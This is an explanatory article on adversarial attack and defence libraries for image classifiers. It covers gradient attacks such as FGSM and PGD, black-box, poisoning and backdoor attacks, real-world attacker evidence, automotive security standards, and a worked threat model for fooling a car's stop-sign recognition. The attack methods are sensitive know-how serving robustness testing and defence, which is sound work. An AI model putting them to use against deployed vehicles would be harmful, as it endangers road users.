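# Adversarial attack and defence toolkits: which threats they cover and how realistic those threats are in perception and driving tests

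## What the toolkits do and how an attacker is described

Adversarial machine learning studies how people can deliberately make machine-learning systems fail, and how to prevent it. Much of the practical work uses free Python libraries such as CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Each library collects published attacks as code that anyone can run. A tester gives the library a trained model and some inputs, picks an attack and its settings, and gets back altered copies of the inputs. The tester then compares how often the model errs on the originals and on the copies.

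*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), cites cases in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. Whether such a result applies to a car on a public road depends on who the attacker is and what that person can tamper with. The tester has to specify this because no toolkit can determine it, and most of the terms below exist for that purpose.

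### What a classifier computes

The simplest target is an image classifier. Its input, x, is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255 or, after rescaling, from 0 to 1. The classifier turns this list into one score per class, called a logit (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

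Training also needs a loss L, which measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives a typical case, in which the VGG-19 network correctly identifies a tiger cat in a photograph but labels it "bus" after a slight change to the pixel values. Such attacks predate deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues recount that two groups showed in 2004 that they could fool the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, two other groups independently found that gradients are effective for attacking both linear models and neural networks.

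Attackers use gradients because they would otherwise have to guess whether to raise or lower each input value. During training, a computer works out how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters moved a little, then moves the parameters so that the loss falls. The same calculation also yields the slope of the loss with respect to each input value, and these slopes make up the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. An attacker leaves the parameters unchanged and uses this gradient to change the pixels in the direction that makes the loss rise.

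### How large a change

An attacker who may change anything can replace the image with a different one, so the test needs a limit on the change. This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε, and is measured with a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one number. The libraries mostly use four norms. The last column of the table is for a colour image of 384×160 pixels, which holds 384 × 160 × 3 = 184,320 values.

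| Norm | What it measures | 3 values, each changed by 0.1 | 184,320 values, each changed by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many values changed | 3 | 184,320 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.3 | 18,432 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.17 | 42.9 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The choice of norm determines which changes the attacker is assumed to make. An ℓ∞ budget permits a faint change everywhere, while an ℓ0 budget permits a drastic change to a few values. A printed patch on a road sign changes a small area drastically, so a small ℓ∞ budget describes it badly. A small norm also does not guarantee that a person would miss the change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the ℓ∞ limit as a stand-in for visual similarity and leaves better measures to future research.

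A budget ε of 8 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255 is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so readers cannot interpret ε unless the report also gives the scale.

### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It is a single line:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

θ stands for the model's parameters, and sign replaces each slope by +1 or −1 (or 0 where the slope is exactly zero). Every pixel value with a nonzero slope therefore moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The sizes of the slopes don't matter because an ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, so moving one by the full amount leaves the others just as free to move. The program then clips the values to the valid range because, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, an 8-bit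 image cannot hold a value below 0 or above 255.

A small linear model shows how the attack works. Its score is the weighted sum of three inputs, with weights (1, −2, 3). A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. The input (0.5, 0.6, 0.4) scores 0.5 − 1.2 + 1.2 = 0.5, so the model outputs A. Suppose A is correct and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.1, which allows each input to change by up to 0.1. The loss rises as the score falls, so the attacker lowers the first and third inputs by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. The new input (0.4, 0.7, 0.3) scores 0.4 − 1.4 + 0.9 = −0.1, so the model outputs B.

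The score moved by 0.6, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 3). In a linear model, no change within the budget can move the score further. If the clean score had been 0.7, the tester could be certain that no attacker with ε = 0.1 could flip the answer. Random changes are much less effective, because only one of the eight ways to move each input up or down by 0.1 flips the answer.

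Goodfellow and colleagues observe that if a model has n weights of average size m, the possible shift in its score is ε·m·n. This shift grows with the number of inputs, while the largest change to any single input stays at ε. If the weights for the 384×160 image average only 0.001 in size, two thousand times smaller than in the example above, their absolute values still add up to 184.32. To flip a score of 0.5, an attacker then needs ε = 0.5 / 184.32, or about 0.0027, which is less than one grey level out of 255. The three-input model needed more than 0.083, or about 21 grey levels.

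A model with more inputs tends to have smaller weights, which partly offsets the effect of the extra inputs. If the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the largest possible shift still grows in proportion to √n. Extra inputs increase the effect of random noise far less, because its positive and negative changes mostly cancel. With equal weights on 184,320 values, the worst-case shift is about 430 times the typical shift from random changes of the same size.

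Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large change, though they note that people can still read the digits easily. The method also worked on nonlinear networks. A maxout network, which is built from piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On ImageNet photographs, they changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large network, with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

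They concluded from these results that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, but that explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly by checking whether an image and its altered copy lie in one region where the network is exactly linear, as the explanation implies. They lay in different regions, and the network was markedly less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The method still works, but the finding suggests that the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to how the network behaves at the far end of the step.

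### Many small steps

The obvious remedy is to take a shorter step, compute the gradient again at the new point, and repeat. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. The symbol Π stands for projection, which brings the result back within the budget if a step exceeds it. For ℓ∞, projection clips each value's total change to the range from −ε to +ε; for ℓ2, it shrinks the whole change until its length is ε. In the three-input example with α = 0.04, two steps move each input by 0.08, a third would take it to 0.12, and projection returns it to 0.10. One big step gives the same result because a linear model has the same slopes everywhere. PGD improves on a single step only where the slopes change along the way, as they do in a deep network.

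PGD can get stuck on a minor peak of the loss, so Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points within the budget for each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes). The peaks it reached lay far apart, but their heights were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will find much better solutions than PGD, which is why PGD became a reference attack. This remains a conjecture, and they acknowledge that rare, much higher peaks may exist where gradient methods seldom reach them.

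PGD as written pushes the loss as high as it can while keeping the change to the input within a fixed budget, ε. Other attacks look for the smallest change that changes the model's answer. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, call the two kinds fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. The usual score for fixed-budget attacks is the attack success rate, the share of inputs that the model gets wrong after a change within ε. Cinà and colleagues warn that this rate depends heavily on the chosen ε, and that a curve over many values of ε is more informative.

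This recipe leaves the step size, number of steps, number of restarts and loss function to the programmer, so two people who implement PGD from it can produce attacks of very different strength. That was the original reason for a shared library. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) argued that nobody can compare benchmarks without standard code, since a good result may come from a robust model or from a weak implementation of the attack. They asked users to report the library version, the attack and every setting, and promised a new major version number whenever a bug fix changed benchmark results. They also wrote that researchers who used CleverHans could be sure that high accuracy meant a robust model. That claim was too strong, since Cinà and colleagues later found large differences in strength between libraries'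 versions of the same attack.

### Evasion and the other three families

The attacks described so far are all evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a model that has already been trained. IBM Research's page on the *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, a library that IBM started and later gave to the Linux Foundation's AI body, lists evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference attacks.

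In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data. Vassilev and colleagues consider this hard in practice, since the attacker needs some control over training, but they record real cases. Users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot in less than a day in 2016, and spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter. Both systems kept learning from what strangers sent them. In a backdoor attack, the variant most relevant to cameras, the attacker plants a pattern in the training images and later shows the same pattern to the finished model. This requires influence over both the training data and the model's input.

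Extraction means stealing a model by sending it queries, where each query is one use of the target model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have shown that an exact copy is impossible, so the attacker aims for a model that behaves much like the original. Extraction is often only preparation for another attack. With a good enough copy, the attacker can compute gradients and use them for evasion.

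Inference attacks target the privacy of the training data. (Engineers also use "inference" to mean running a model, which is a separate sense.) The simplest version guesses that a record was in the training set if the model's loss on it is lower than the average loss on training records. A successful attack harms the people in the data but does not affect the car's steering.

There are other threats besides these four. Vassilev and colleagues also describe energy-latency attacks, which disrupt a system's availability through queries alone. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of systems that act in the physical world, adds attackers who disrupt communication or timing, or who compromise software updates.

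### The parts of a threat model

*Physical AI* also states that an attack success rate has meaning only under a defined threat model. A threat model sets out the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that robustness claims need one to be falsifiable. Without one, the claim "this model is robust" is either impossible to refute, because it specifies no attacker to test against, or trivial to refute, because an attacker without limits can replace the whole image. An experiment can refute the more specific claim that "this model keeps 60% accuracy when an attacker who has the weights changes each pixel by at most 8 out of 255".

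The attacker's goal can be untargeted or targeted. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines an untargeted attack as successful if C(x_adv) ≠ y, where C(x_adv) is the classifier's answer on the adversarial input and y is the true class. A targeted attack succeeds only if C(x_adv) equals a class that the attacker chose beforehand. Any misreading of a stop sign would count as untargeted success, while a targeted attack might require the classifier to read it as a speed limit of 100. Targeted success rates will therefore usually be lower and should be reported in a separate table column from untargeted ones.

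Knowledge covers what the attacker has learned about the system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists what a defender might reveal or keep secret: the architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, and any randomness the defence uses when it runs. Access covers where the attacker can act and what the system returns. It is separate from knowledge, although much of the literature treats it as part of knowledge or capabilities. For example, an attacker may know every weight of an openly published network but be unable to write numbers into a car's image buffer, while someone who owns the car may know nothing about the network.

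Limits on an attacker include the perturbation budget, the number of queries and the computing effort. A defence that relies on limited computing effort deserves some suspicion. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* notes that a defence has not made the model more robust if it only makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one.

That work also argues that a compelling threat model should give the attacker at least knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm, and permission to send queries. Brendel and colleagues start from what an outsider can get from a deployed product, which is often just the model's final decision. The two positions differ partly because they suit different purposes. Anyone claiming that a defence works should assume that its design will leak, whereas testing how exposed a particular car is today requires an attacker with the access that car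 actually allows.

### What the attacker gets back

White-box access means the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, as the fast gradient sign method and PGD require. Vassilev and colleagues concede that this is a very strong assumption but defend it as a way to test the worst case. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) calls it the most common setting in robustness research. Black-box access means the attacker has no parameters or gradients and sees at most the model's outputs. Cases in between, such as a known architecture with unknown weights, are called grey-box. *BlackboxBench* (2023) sorts black-box attacks into score-based, decision-based and transfer-based. The first two kinds query the model, and the benchmark implements 29 attacks of those kinds alone.

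A score-based attack estimates the gradient from the logits or probabilities that the model returns. In the three-input example, raising the first input by 0.01 lifts the score from 0.50 to 0.51, so the slope there is 1. Doing the same for the other two inputs gives slopes of −2 and 3. The attacker has the whole gradient after four queries, and the attack proceeds as before. Changing one value at a time on the 384×160 image would take 184,321 queries for a single gradient. Researchers have therefore worked on reducing the number of queries, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000.

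If a model returns only its final answer, small changes to the input usually have no visible effect, so the attacker has no slope to measure. The Boundary Attack, by Brendel and colleagues, was the first effective decision-based attack on large image networks, meaning that it uses only the final answer. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves towards the original. In each round it takes a random sideways step, then a small step towards the original, and keeps the new image only if the answer is still wrong. It adjusts the length of the sideways step so that about half of these steps still produce a wrong answer. The attack ends when it can't move closer to the original without the model answering correctly.

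The Boundary Attack's results were surprisingly good for so little information. On 250 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50 network, its median squared change was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ per value. DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack with full access to gradients, reached 7.5 × 10⁻⁸, and the white-box attack of Carlini and Wagner, run at its default settings, did worse than both at 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. The Boundary Attack was also used on two commercial recognition models from Clarifai. It assumes that the attacker can keep submitting slightly different images and reading the answers, which is easy with an online service but much harder with a moving car.

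A transfer attack can work without querying the target. The attacker trains or obtains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and presents the altered image to the target. This works because different networks often make the same mistakes on the same altered image, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted. Brendel and colleagues cite success rates of up to 100% in certain scenarios for images built against several substitutes at once, but they note that the attacker needs information about the training data.

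Transfer attacks are considerably weaker against models trained to resist attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples, and it classified about 64% of images correctly under transfer attacks and 46% under white-box PGD. The 64% figure alone would overstate the network's robustness to an attacker who has its weights.

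## Describing a realistic attacker before choosing an attack

Before picking an attack from a library, the tester has to decide whether an attacker could get the model weights from a particular car, because white-box and transfer attacks can give very different results. Most of the evidence on what attackers do and what they can access comes from spam, phishing and business software, so it only partly applies to cars.

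### What real attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), a group of academics and industry security researchers, tried to find out whether criminals use adversarial examples at all. In *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, they began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. It held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned 2 of them, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned 6. In his slides for the paper, Apruzzese (2023) wrote that the group had found no evidence in the database of a real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

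A database of reported failures misses every attack that nobody recognised, so the group also looked at the logs of a commercial detector that uses several image classifiers to spot phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 screenshots of these pages to find 100 that could plausibly be adversarial examples. In 25 of the 100, the attacker had restyled the company's name. The logo was blurry in 23 and cropped in 20, and the name was missing in 16. Attackers can do all of this without computing gradients, and phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

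Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be certain, because a screenshot doesn't show how the page's maker arrived at it. The sample also contains only pages that the detector could not classify confidently, so it would miss a fully successful attack, which the detector would confidently classify as harmless. The study therefore shows that simple tricks are common and work to some degree, but it can't rule out that a few skilled attackers went unnoticed.

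Another of their case studies shows why a published attack may be hard to use against a real product. On Facebook, a spammer's post has to get past four layers of defence, which check in turn whether a script is acting, whether the account is genuine, whether its behaviour looks normal and whether the content is forbidden. Most published attacks target a classifier like the one in the last layer. The first layer blocks rapid repeated requests, which many black-box attacks depend on. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and may get different responses to the same post. Similarly, a wrong answer from a car's sign classifier matters only if the rest of the driving software acts on it.

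The remaining case study shows that an attack using few queries can still take a great deal of expert labour. In a 2021 contest, participants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but fooled seven detectors, each of which returned a probability. Four teams succeeded on all seventy combinations of page and detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Researchers often measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries, and by that measure the winners' attack took the least. But the winning team was two people who finished on day 42, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners deliberately waited to see how others did, so 42 days overstates their effort. The fourth team's thousands of queries were automated and probably took little human work.

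Later work has mostly repeated this picture. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which deals with systems that detect network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese as saying that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients to avoid detection. This is weak confirmation because it repeats the earlier finding without a new count of incidents. Vassilev and colleagues sound more worried in the 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy, where they write that attacks on machine learning have worked under real-world conditions and have steadily increased in sophistication and impact. The two statements are compatible, since researchers can demonstrate an attack under real-world conditions long before any criminal uses it.

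*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) also accepts that attackers may not compute gradients, but points out that they could try random changes and keep whichever works best. The study's own attack follows the same strategy, except that it first uses gradients to pick out promising changes. On this view, a defender who sees no gradient-based attacks in the wild learns something about attackers' methods but little about how vulnerable the model is.

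### How often the assumptions of an attack hold

Another way to judge realism is to ask developers what an outsider can reach. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) report a survey, run between April and July 2023, of 271 people who work with AI in industry. About half had models in production, and 9.2% worked for car makers or their suppliers. The researchers distinguished access for employees and clients from access for third parties, meaning anyone, and compared the answers on third-party access with the access that six well-studied attacks require. The table splits evasion into its two versions.

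| Attack | What the attacker must reach | Respondents reporting such access |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | training data and the finished model's inputs | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | inputs and weights | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | inputs, without the weights | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
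| Property inference (deducing general facts about the training data) | weights | 4.8% |

Each of the six attacks is possible against at least one of the 271 systems, but white-box evasion, the setting that PGD assumes, is possible against about eleven. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because a quarter of the respondents skipped at least one question about access.

Black-box attacks fit far more systems if query limits are ignored. According to Grosse and colleagues, 36.5% of respondents allowed outsiders no queries, 15.6% allowed fewer than 100, and about as many set no limit, with few in between. Of the eleven black-box attacks in the comparison, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only two needed fewer than 100. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would work within the limits of about 24% of the systems. Reducing the number from 5,000 to 1,000 is good research, but it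 makes little difference to an outsider who is allowed either fifty queries or an unlimited number.

The 6.6% figure probably understates the risk of poisoning, because it covers only direct access to the final training set. Many respondents who kept that set closed had drawn part of it from public sources, and one in ten of them had drawn more than 75% of it from there. In addition, 48.1% of all respondents fine-tuned models trained by someone else, so an attacker might tamper with the original model instead. However, in 13 of the 16 poisoning papers compared, the assumed attacker alters 10–30% of the data, and at most 10.7% of respondents drew a share of that size from public sources.

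These are the developers' own reports, and developers may not know every way into their systems. Grosse and colleagues' margin of error of about 6% is optimistic because it assumes a random sample, whereas they recruited through social media, online communities and personal contacts. They also did not break the results down by application. This matters a lot for cars, because a stranger cannot send an image file to a car's sign classifier but can put something in front of its camera from the pavement. Weights are not always secret either. Apruzzese and colleagues list OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program with public source code, as an open system. An attacker who studies such a system has access to much of what most outsiders in the survey could not reach.

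### Counting the attacker's costs

To see what researchers were assuming, Apruzzese and colleagues read all 88 papers on attacks and defences that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% experimented on images, 20% on a real machine-learning system, and 27% did not mention costs. The papers also used basic terms differently. In one, a black-box attacker knows nothing about the target and has no similar data, while in another the attacker has ready-trained models for the same task, which makes a transfer attack much easier. The success rates in these two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

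They recommend describing what the attacker knows and can do for every component of the system, because "white-box" and "black-box" usually refer only to the model. The threat model should state whether the attacker's knowledge of each component is perfect, limited or zero, and whether the attacker can read the component, change it or both. It should also specify what a query returns, such as a label or a list of probabilities. Testers who use "evasion" to mean only altering inputs to a trained model should define the term, because security engineers use it for getting past a detector by any method.

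They also want every threat model to include costs. The defender first estimates how likely an attack is by comparing the attacker's likely benefit with the cost of the attack. The defender then combines that likelihood with the damage to estimate the risk, and compares the risk with the cost of a countermeasure, including computing time and upkeep. The costs to both attacker and defender include human time and skill. In a discussion they quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, similarly said that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces many different attacks without a recognisable mark, rather than computing an adversarial example.

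Describing the attacker first rules out some threat models that seem realistic. An attacker with almost no access is unlikely to carry out an extremely elaborate attack if a simpler one would achieve the same goal. Researchers sometimes consider such an attack realistic because it requires little access, and overlook how elaborate it is.

The estimate of the attacker's benefit is the least reliable part. Spammers and phishers want money and attack every day, so a company can observe what they try. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign may be a vandal, a blackmailer or a person with a grudge. The evidence above includes no incident of that kind, so a confident figure for likelihood would be mostly guesswork.

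### The case for worst-case tests, and where it stops

A norm-bounded test is appealing because it requires no guess about an attacker's motives. Two laboratories that run the same attack with the same settings and ε on the same model can compare their results, whereas a loose description of an attacker is too vague to reproduce. The test can also reveal a weakness years before anyone exploits it.

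Attacks also get easier over time, because one that takes a specialist months to invent takes other people an afternoon once a library includes it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones, and it circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference. A tester who had approved those seven because no known attack broke them would soon have been wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues accept much of this. They think it is appropriate for researchers to assume attackers with perfect knowledge, and reasonable for companies with limited budgets to deal with common threats first. They also cite a finding that attackers with limited knowledge can come much closer to white-box success than earlier estimates suggested.

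The logic behind worst-case testing is sound but has conditions. Let B be the set of all images within the budget ε of the original, and S the set of images that a real attacker could make the camera record or the computer receive. If every image in S is also in B, then

max over S of L(x′, y) ≤ max over B of L(x′, y)

The real attacker can't raise the loss above its value on the worst image within the budget. A model that classifies every image in B correctly is therefore safe from that attacker, regardless of what the attacker knows.

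One condition is that the tester has found the image in B with the highest loss. An attack such as PGD only shows that the highest loss is at least the value it reached. If the attack fails, a better one may still succeed.

The more serious condition, that S lies inside B, usually fails for roadside attacks. Suppose a printed patch covers 40×40 pixels of the 384×160 image from the previous section. It changes up to 4,800 of the 184,320 values, or 2.6% of them, and it may turn black into white. Under a common ℓ∞ budget of 8 grey levels, B contains no patch that changes even one value by more than 8. Raising ε to 255 would include every patch, along with every other possible image. With values scaled from 0 to 1, changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 13.5, but the patch can reach 69.3, so an ℓ2 budget of 13.5 can exclude it too. An ℓ0 budget of 4,800 values includes all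 such patches, but it also includes 4,800 altered values scattered over the sky and the road, which a printed patch cannot produce.

So a model can pass at ε = 8 and still be fooled by a sticker. It can also fail on a PGD image that no object in front of the lens could create. The result therefore doesn't measure roadside risk, whether the model passes or fails. It is still useful for comparing two versions of a model, or as a quick warning that the model's answers change too easily.

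A norm ball of radius ε fits best when the attacker can change pixel values directly, but that attacker has the least reason to stay within it. A small ε makes sense if a person looks at the image and would notice a change. Nobody looks at the individual frames on their way to a car's computer, so an attacker who controls them can substitute a recording of an empty road unless a software check would catch it. If there is such a check, the threat model should describe it, since it is the attacker's real limit.

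### What the standards ask for

Car makers already have a procedure for this kind of judgement in ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 engineering standard for the cybersecurity of road vehicles. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), the standard calls for a feasibility rating for each attack path, the sequence of steps that leads to the attacker's goal. The rating is high if the path takes little effort, and drops to medium, low or very low as the effort increases.

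The standard offers three ways to arrive at the rating. The attack-potential approach, which comes from an older standard for evaluating the security of IT products, uses five factors:

- elapsed time, to find the weakness and carry out the attack
- specialist expertise
- knowledge of the item, from public information to closely guarded design details
- window of opportunity, meaning how easily and for how long the attacker can get at the target
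- equipment, from household items to custom-built devices

itemis, in *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry by a software vendor, adds that the rating does not express a probability. Attackers choose the path with the least effort, so the engineer estimates what the attack costs them. This avoids guessing how many people want to crash cars. It also means that ε has no place in the rating, since the size of a change to the pixels is not an effort.

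No Magic, whose modelling software supports the method, describes it as a sum in which each factor gets a number and the total determines the rating. If an attack is easy in four respects and nearly impossible in the fifth, the total may still look moderate, even though the fifth makes the whole attack nearly impossible. *PSP Framework* (2023) also objects that engineers can't adapt the standard's predefined weights, which can lead to misleading results. It is therefore wise to report all five factors along with the total.

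Unlike ISO/SAE 21434, which describes engineering practice, UN Regulation 155 has legal force in the countries that apply it. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the vehicle-security vendor VicOne, the regulation has covered all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires manufacturers to complete an "exhaustive" risk assessment before a vehicle type is approved. The assessment must cover interactions between the vehicle's parts, risks from suppliers, every threat in an annex to the regulation, and "any other relevant risk". VicOne's *What is UN R155?* counts 69 attack vectors or risks in that annex. Because the assessment must also cover other relevant risks, manufacturers can't ignore a relevant attack on machine learning just because the annex doesn't list it.

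The manufacturer must also test its security measures before approval. The authority then tests a vehicle itself or together with the manufacturer, concentrating on the risks that the assessment rated high. The threat model therefore affects what gets tested, since an attack that the manufacturer rates as low risk may get little testing from anyone. After approval, the manufacturer has to keep monitoring vehicles for attacks, preserve data that investigators could use, and report at least once a year. The regulation's requirements for vehicle types don't specify an attack algorithm, an ε or a minimum accuracy under attack, so a table of PGD results can support a risk assessment but can't replace it.

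The NIST taxonomy is voluntary and mainly supplies vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's aim, which may be to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong results or extract private information. They also list six capabilities. An attacker may be able to control the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at run time or the source code, or to send queries. The sixth is a restriction on whether the attacker can also set the labels of the training data. The taxonomy deliberately gives no advice on how much risk is acceptable, and it leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity. That division is a problem for cars. An attacker may need a conventional break-in before any adversarial example is useful, so a threat model has to include both steps.

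### Four attackers and one car

This section uses an imaginary car with one forward-facing camera. A cable carries the images to a computer that recognises stop signs and brakes for them. The manufacturer keeps the model's weights secret, sends software updates over the air, and trains the model partly on images from public sources. Each attacker below wants the car to drive past a stop sign without stopping. The ratings are rough judgements, and an engineer with the design documents would revise them.

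| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alters frames between camera and computer | months | several specialists | confidential design details | must get into the car or its software | custom electronics, or a software exploit | very low |
| Places a printed object by the road | hours if crude, weeks if optimised | none if crude, machine-learning skills if optimised | public | any public road | printer | high if crude, medium if optimised |
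| Shines light into the camera | days to blind it, months to control what it records | some optics, or a specialist for control | type and position of the camera | a few seconds, in the camera's view | strong lamp or laser, or a custom projector for control | medium to blind it, low to control what it records |
| Tampers with training data or weights | months, including the wait for retraining | machine-learning specialist | data sources, or the manufacturer's build process | easy for public images, very hard for the build process | ordinary computer | low |

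A standard PGD test imitates the attacker who alters frames. He needs the model's weights as well as the connection, although he may be able to read them from the car's computer if he has already taken it over. By then he may have simpler options than changing pixels, such as suppressing the message that a sign is present. A car's owner has a much better opportunity because he can open the car at home for as long as he likes. This should raise the rating, but few owners want their own car to run a stop sign. Researchers who take cars apart are more likely to try it.

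Under the least-effort rule, an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign would put a bag over it, which requires no machine learning. With an optimised printed patch, human drivers can still see a stop sign, so nobody reports it and it may stay up for weeks. If the attacker doesn't need stealth, the patch only adds work. An attacker also doesn't always have to make a model err. Apruzzese and colleagues mention an experiment in which real cars stopped for flat projections of human figures, just as the cars' developers had intended them to stop for anything shaped like a person.

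An attacker can shine light into a camera's lens to blind it or to make it record a chosen false image. Blinding turns part of the image white, and the danger depends on how the car responds to the missing part. Producing a chosen false image is far harder, because the attacker has to aim at a moving lens and match the camera's exposure. The table rates the two attacks separately because a single success rate for "sensor attacks" would mix them up.

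The fourth attacker has a low rating but can do widespread damage, because altered weights reach every car that installs the update, while a printed object affects only the cars that pass it. A manufacturer could therefore reasonably spend more on protecting its build process than on resisting patches, even though patches are an easier attack. An attacker who poisons images doesn't know whether the manufacturer will collect them or whether their effect will survive training. If he plants a backdoor, he also has to show the trigger pattern to the finished car, so he needs the same opportunity as the second attacker.

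Only the feasibility rating ends there. Before running a test, the engineer still needs the component-by-component description that Apruzzese and colleagues recommend. For the attacker with an optimised patch, it could look like this:

| Component | Knowledge | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road scene | perfect | yes | one printed object, at most 30×30 cm |
| Camera | limited: type and position | no | only through the scene |
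| Image preparation (cropping, scaling) | zero | no | no |
| Sign classifier | limited: likely architecture, no weights | no | no |
| Braking rules | zero | only whether the car brakes | no |

In the rest of the threat model, the attacker's goal is to make the car pass the stop line without stopping, in daylight, while human drivers still recognise the sign. The attacker has three weeks, a colour printer and a substitute network trained on public images, and can watch the car approach at most ten times before the test. The attack succeeds if the car fails to stop in at least 5 of 20 approaches, provided that it stopped every time in 20 runs without the attack. A security engineer can dispute any of these numbers, for instance by arguing that an attacker could rent the same model of car and watch a thousand approaches. The tester would then change that number and run the test again. A patch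 attack computed on the substitute network fits this threat model. PGD on the car's own weights requires access that this attacker lacks, so the report should list its success rate under a different attacker.

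## Choosing a library: what each covers and leaves out

To test against the printed-patch attacker, who has a printer and a substitute network, a tester needs a library that can design a patch. Of the five general-purpose libraries in the table below, only ART has such an attack. The others concentrate on small pixel changes to images. A tester who picks a library for its long list of attacks can end up with dozens, none of which fits the threat model.

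### What the libraries contain

ART has by far the widest scope. Its page on PyPI, the Python package index, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20*, lists support for the main neural network frameworks (TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch) and for libraries for other kinds of model, such as scikit-learn and XGBoost. ART handles images, tables, audio and video, and supports tasks including object detection and speech recognition. It has attacks from all four families (evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference), evasion attacks for each of the common norms, and a large set of defences.

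Foolbox covers only evasion attacks, mostly on image classifiers. Its developers rewrote version 3 on top of EagerPy, which lets the same attack code run in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. The documentation lists separate versions of some attacks for ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Testers can pass a list of perturbation budgets in one call. The example on PyPI's *Foolbox* page runs PGD at eight values of ε from 0 to 1, which gives the curve that Cinà and colleagues recommend over a single success rate. The result at ε = 0 is the model's error rate without an attack.

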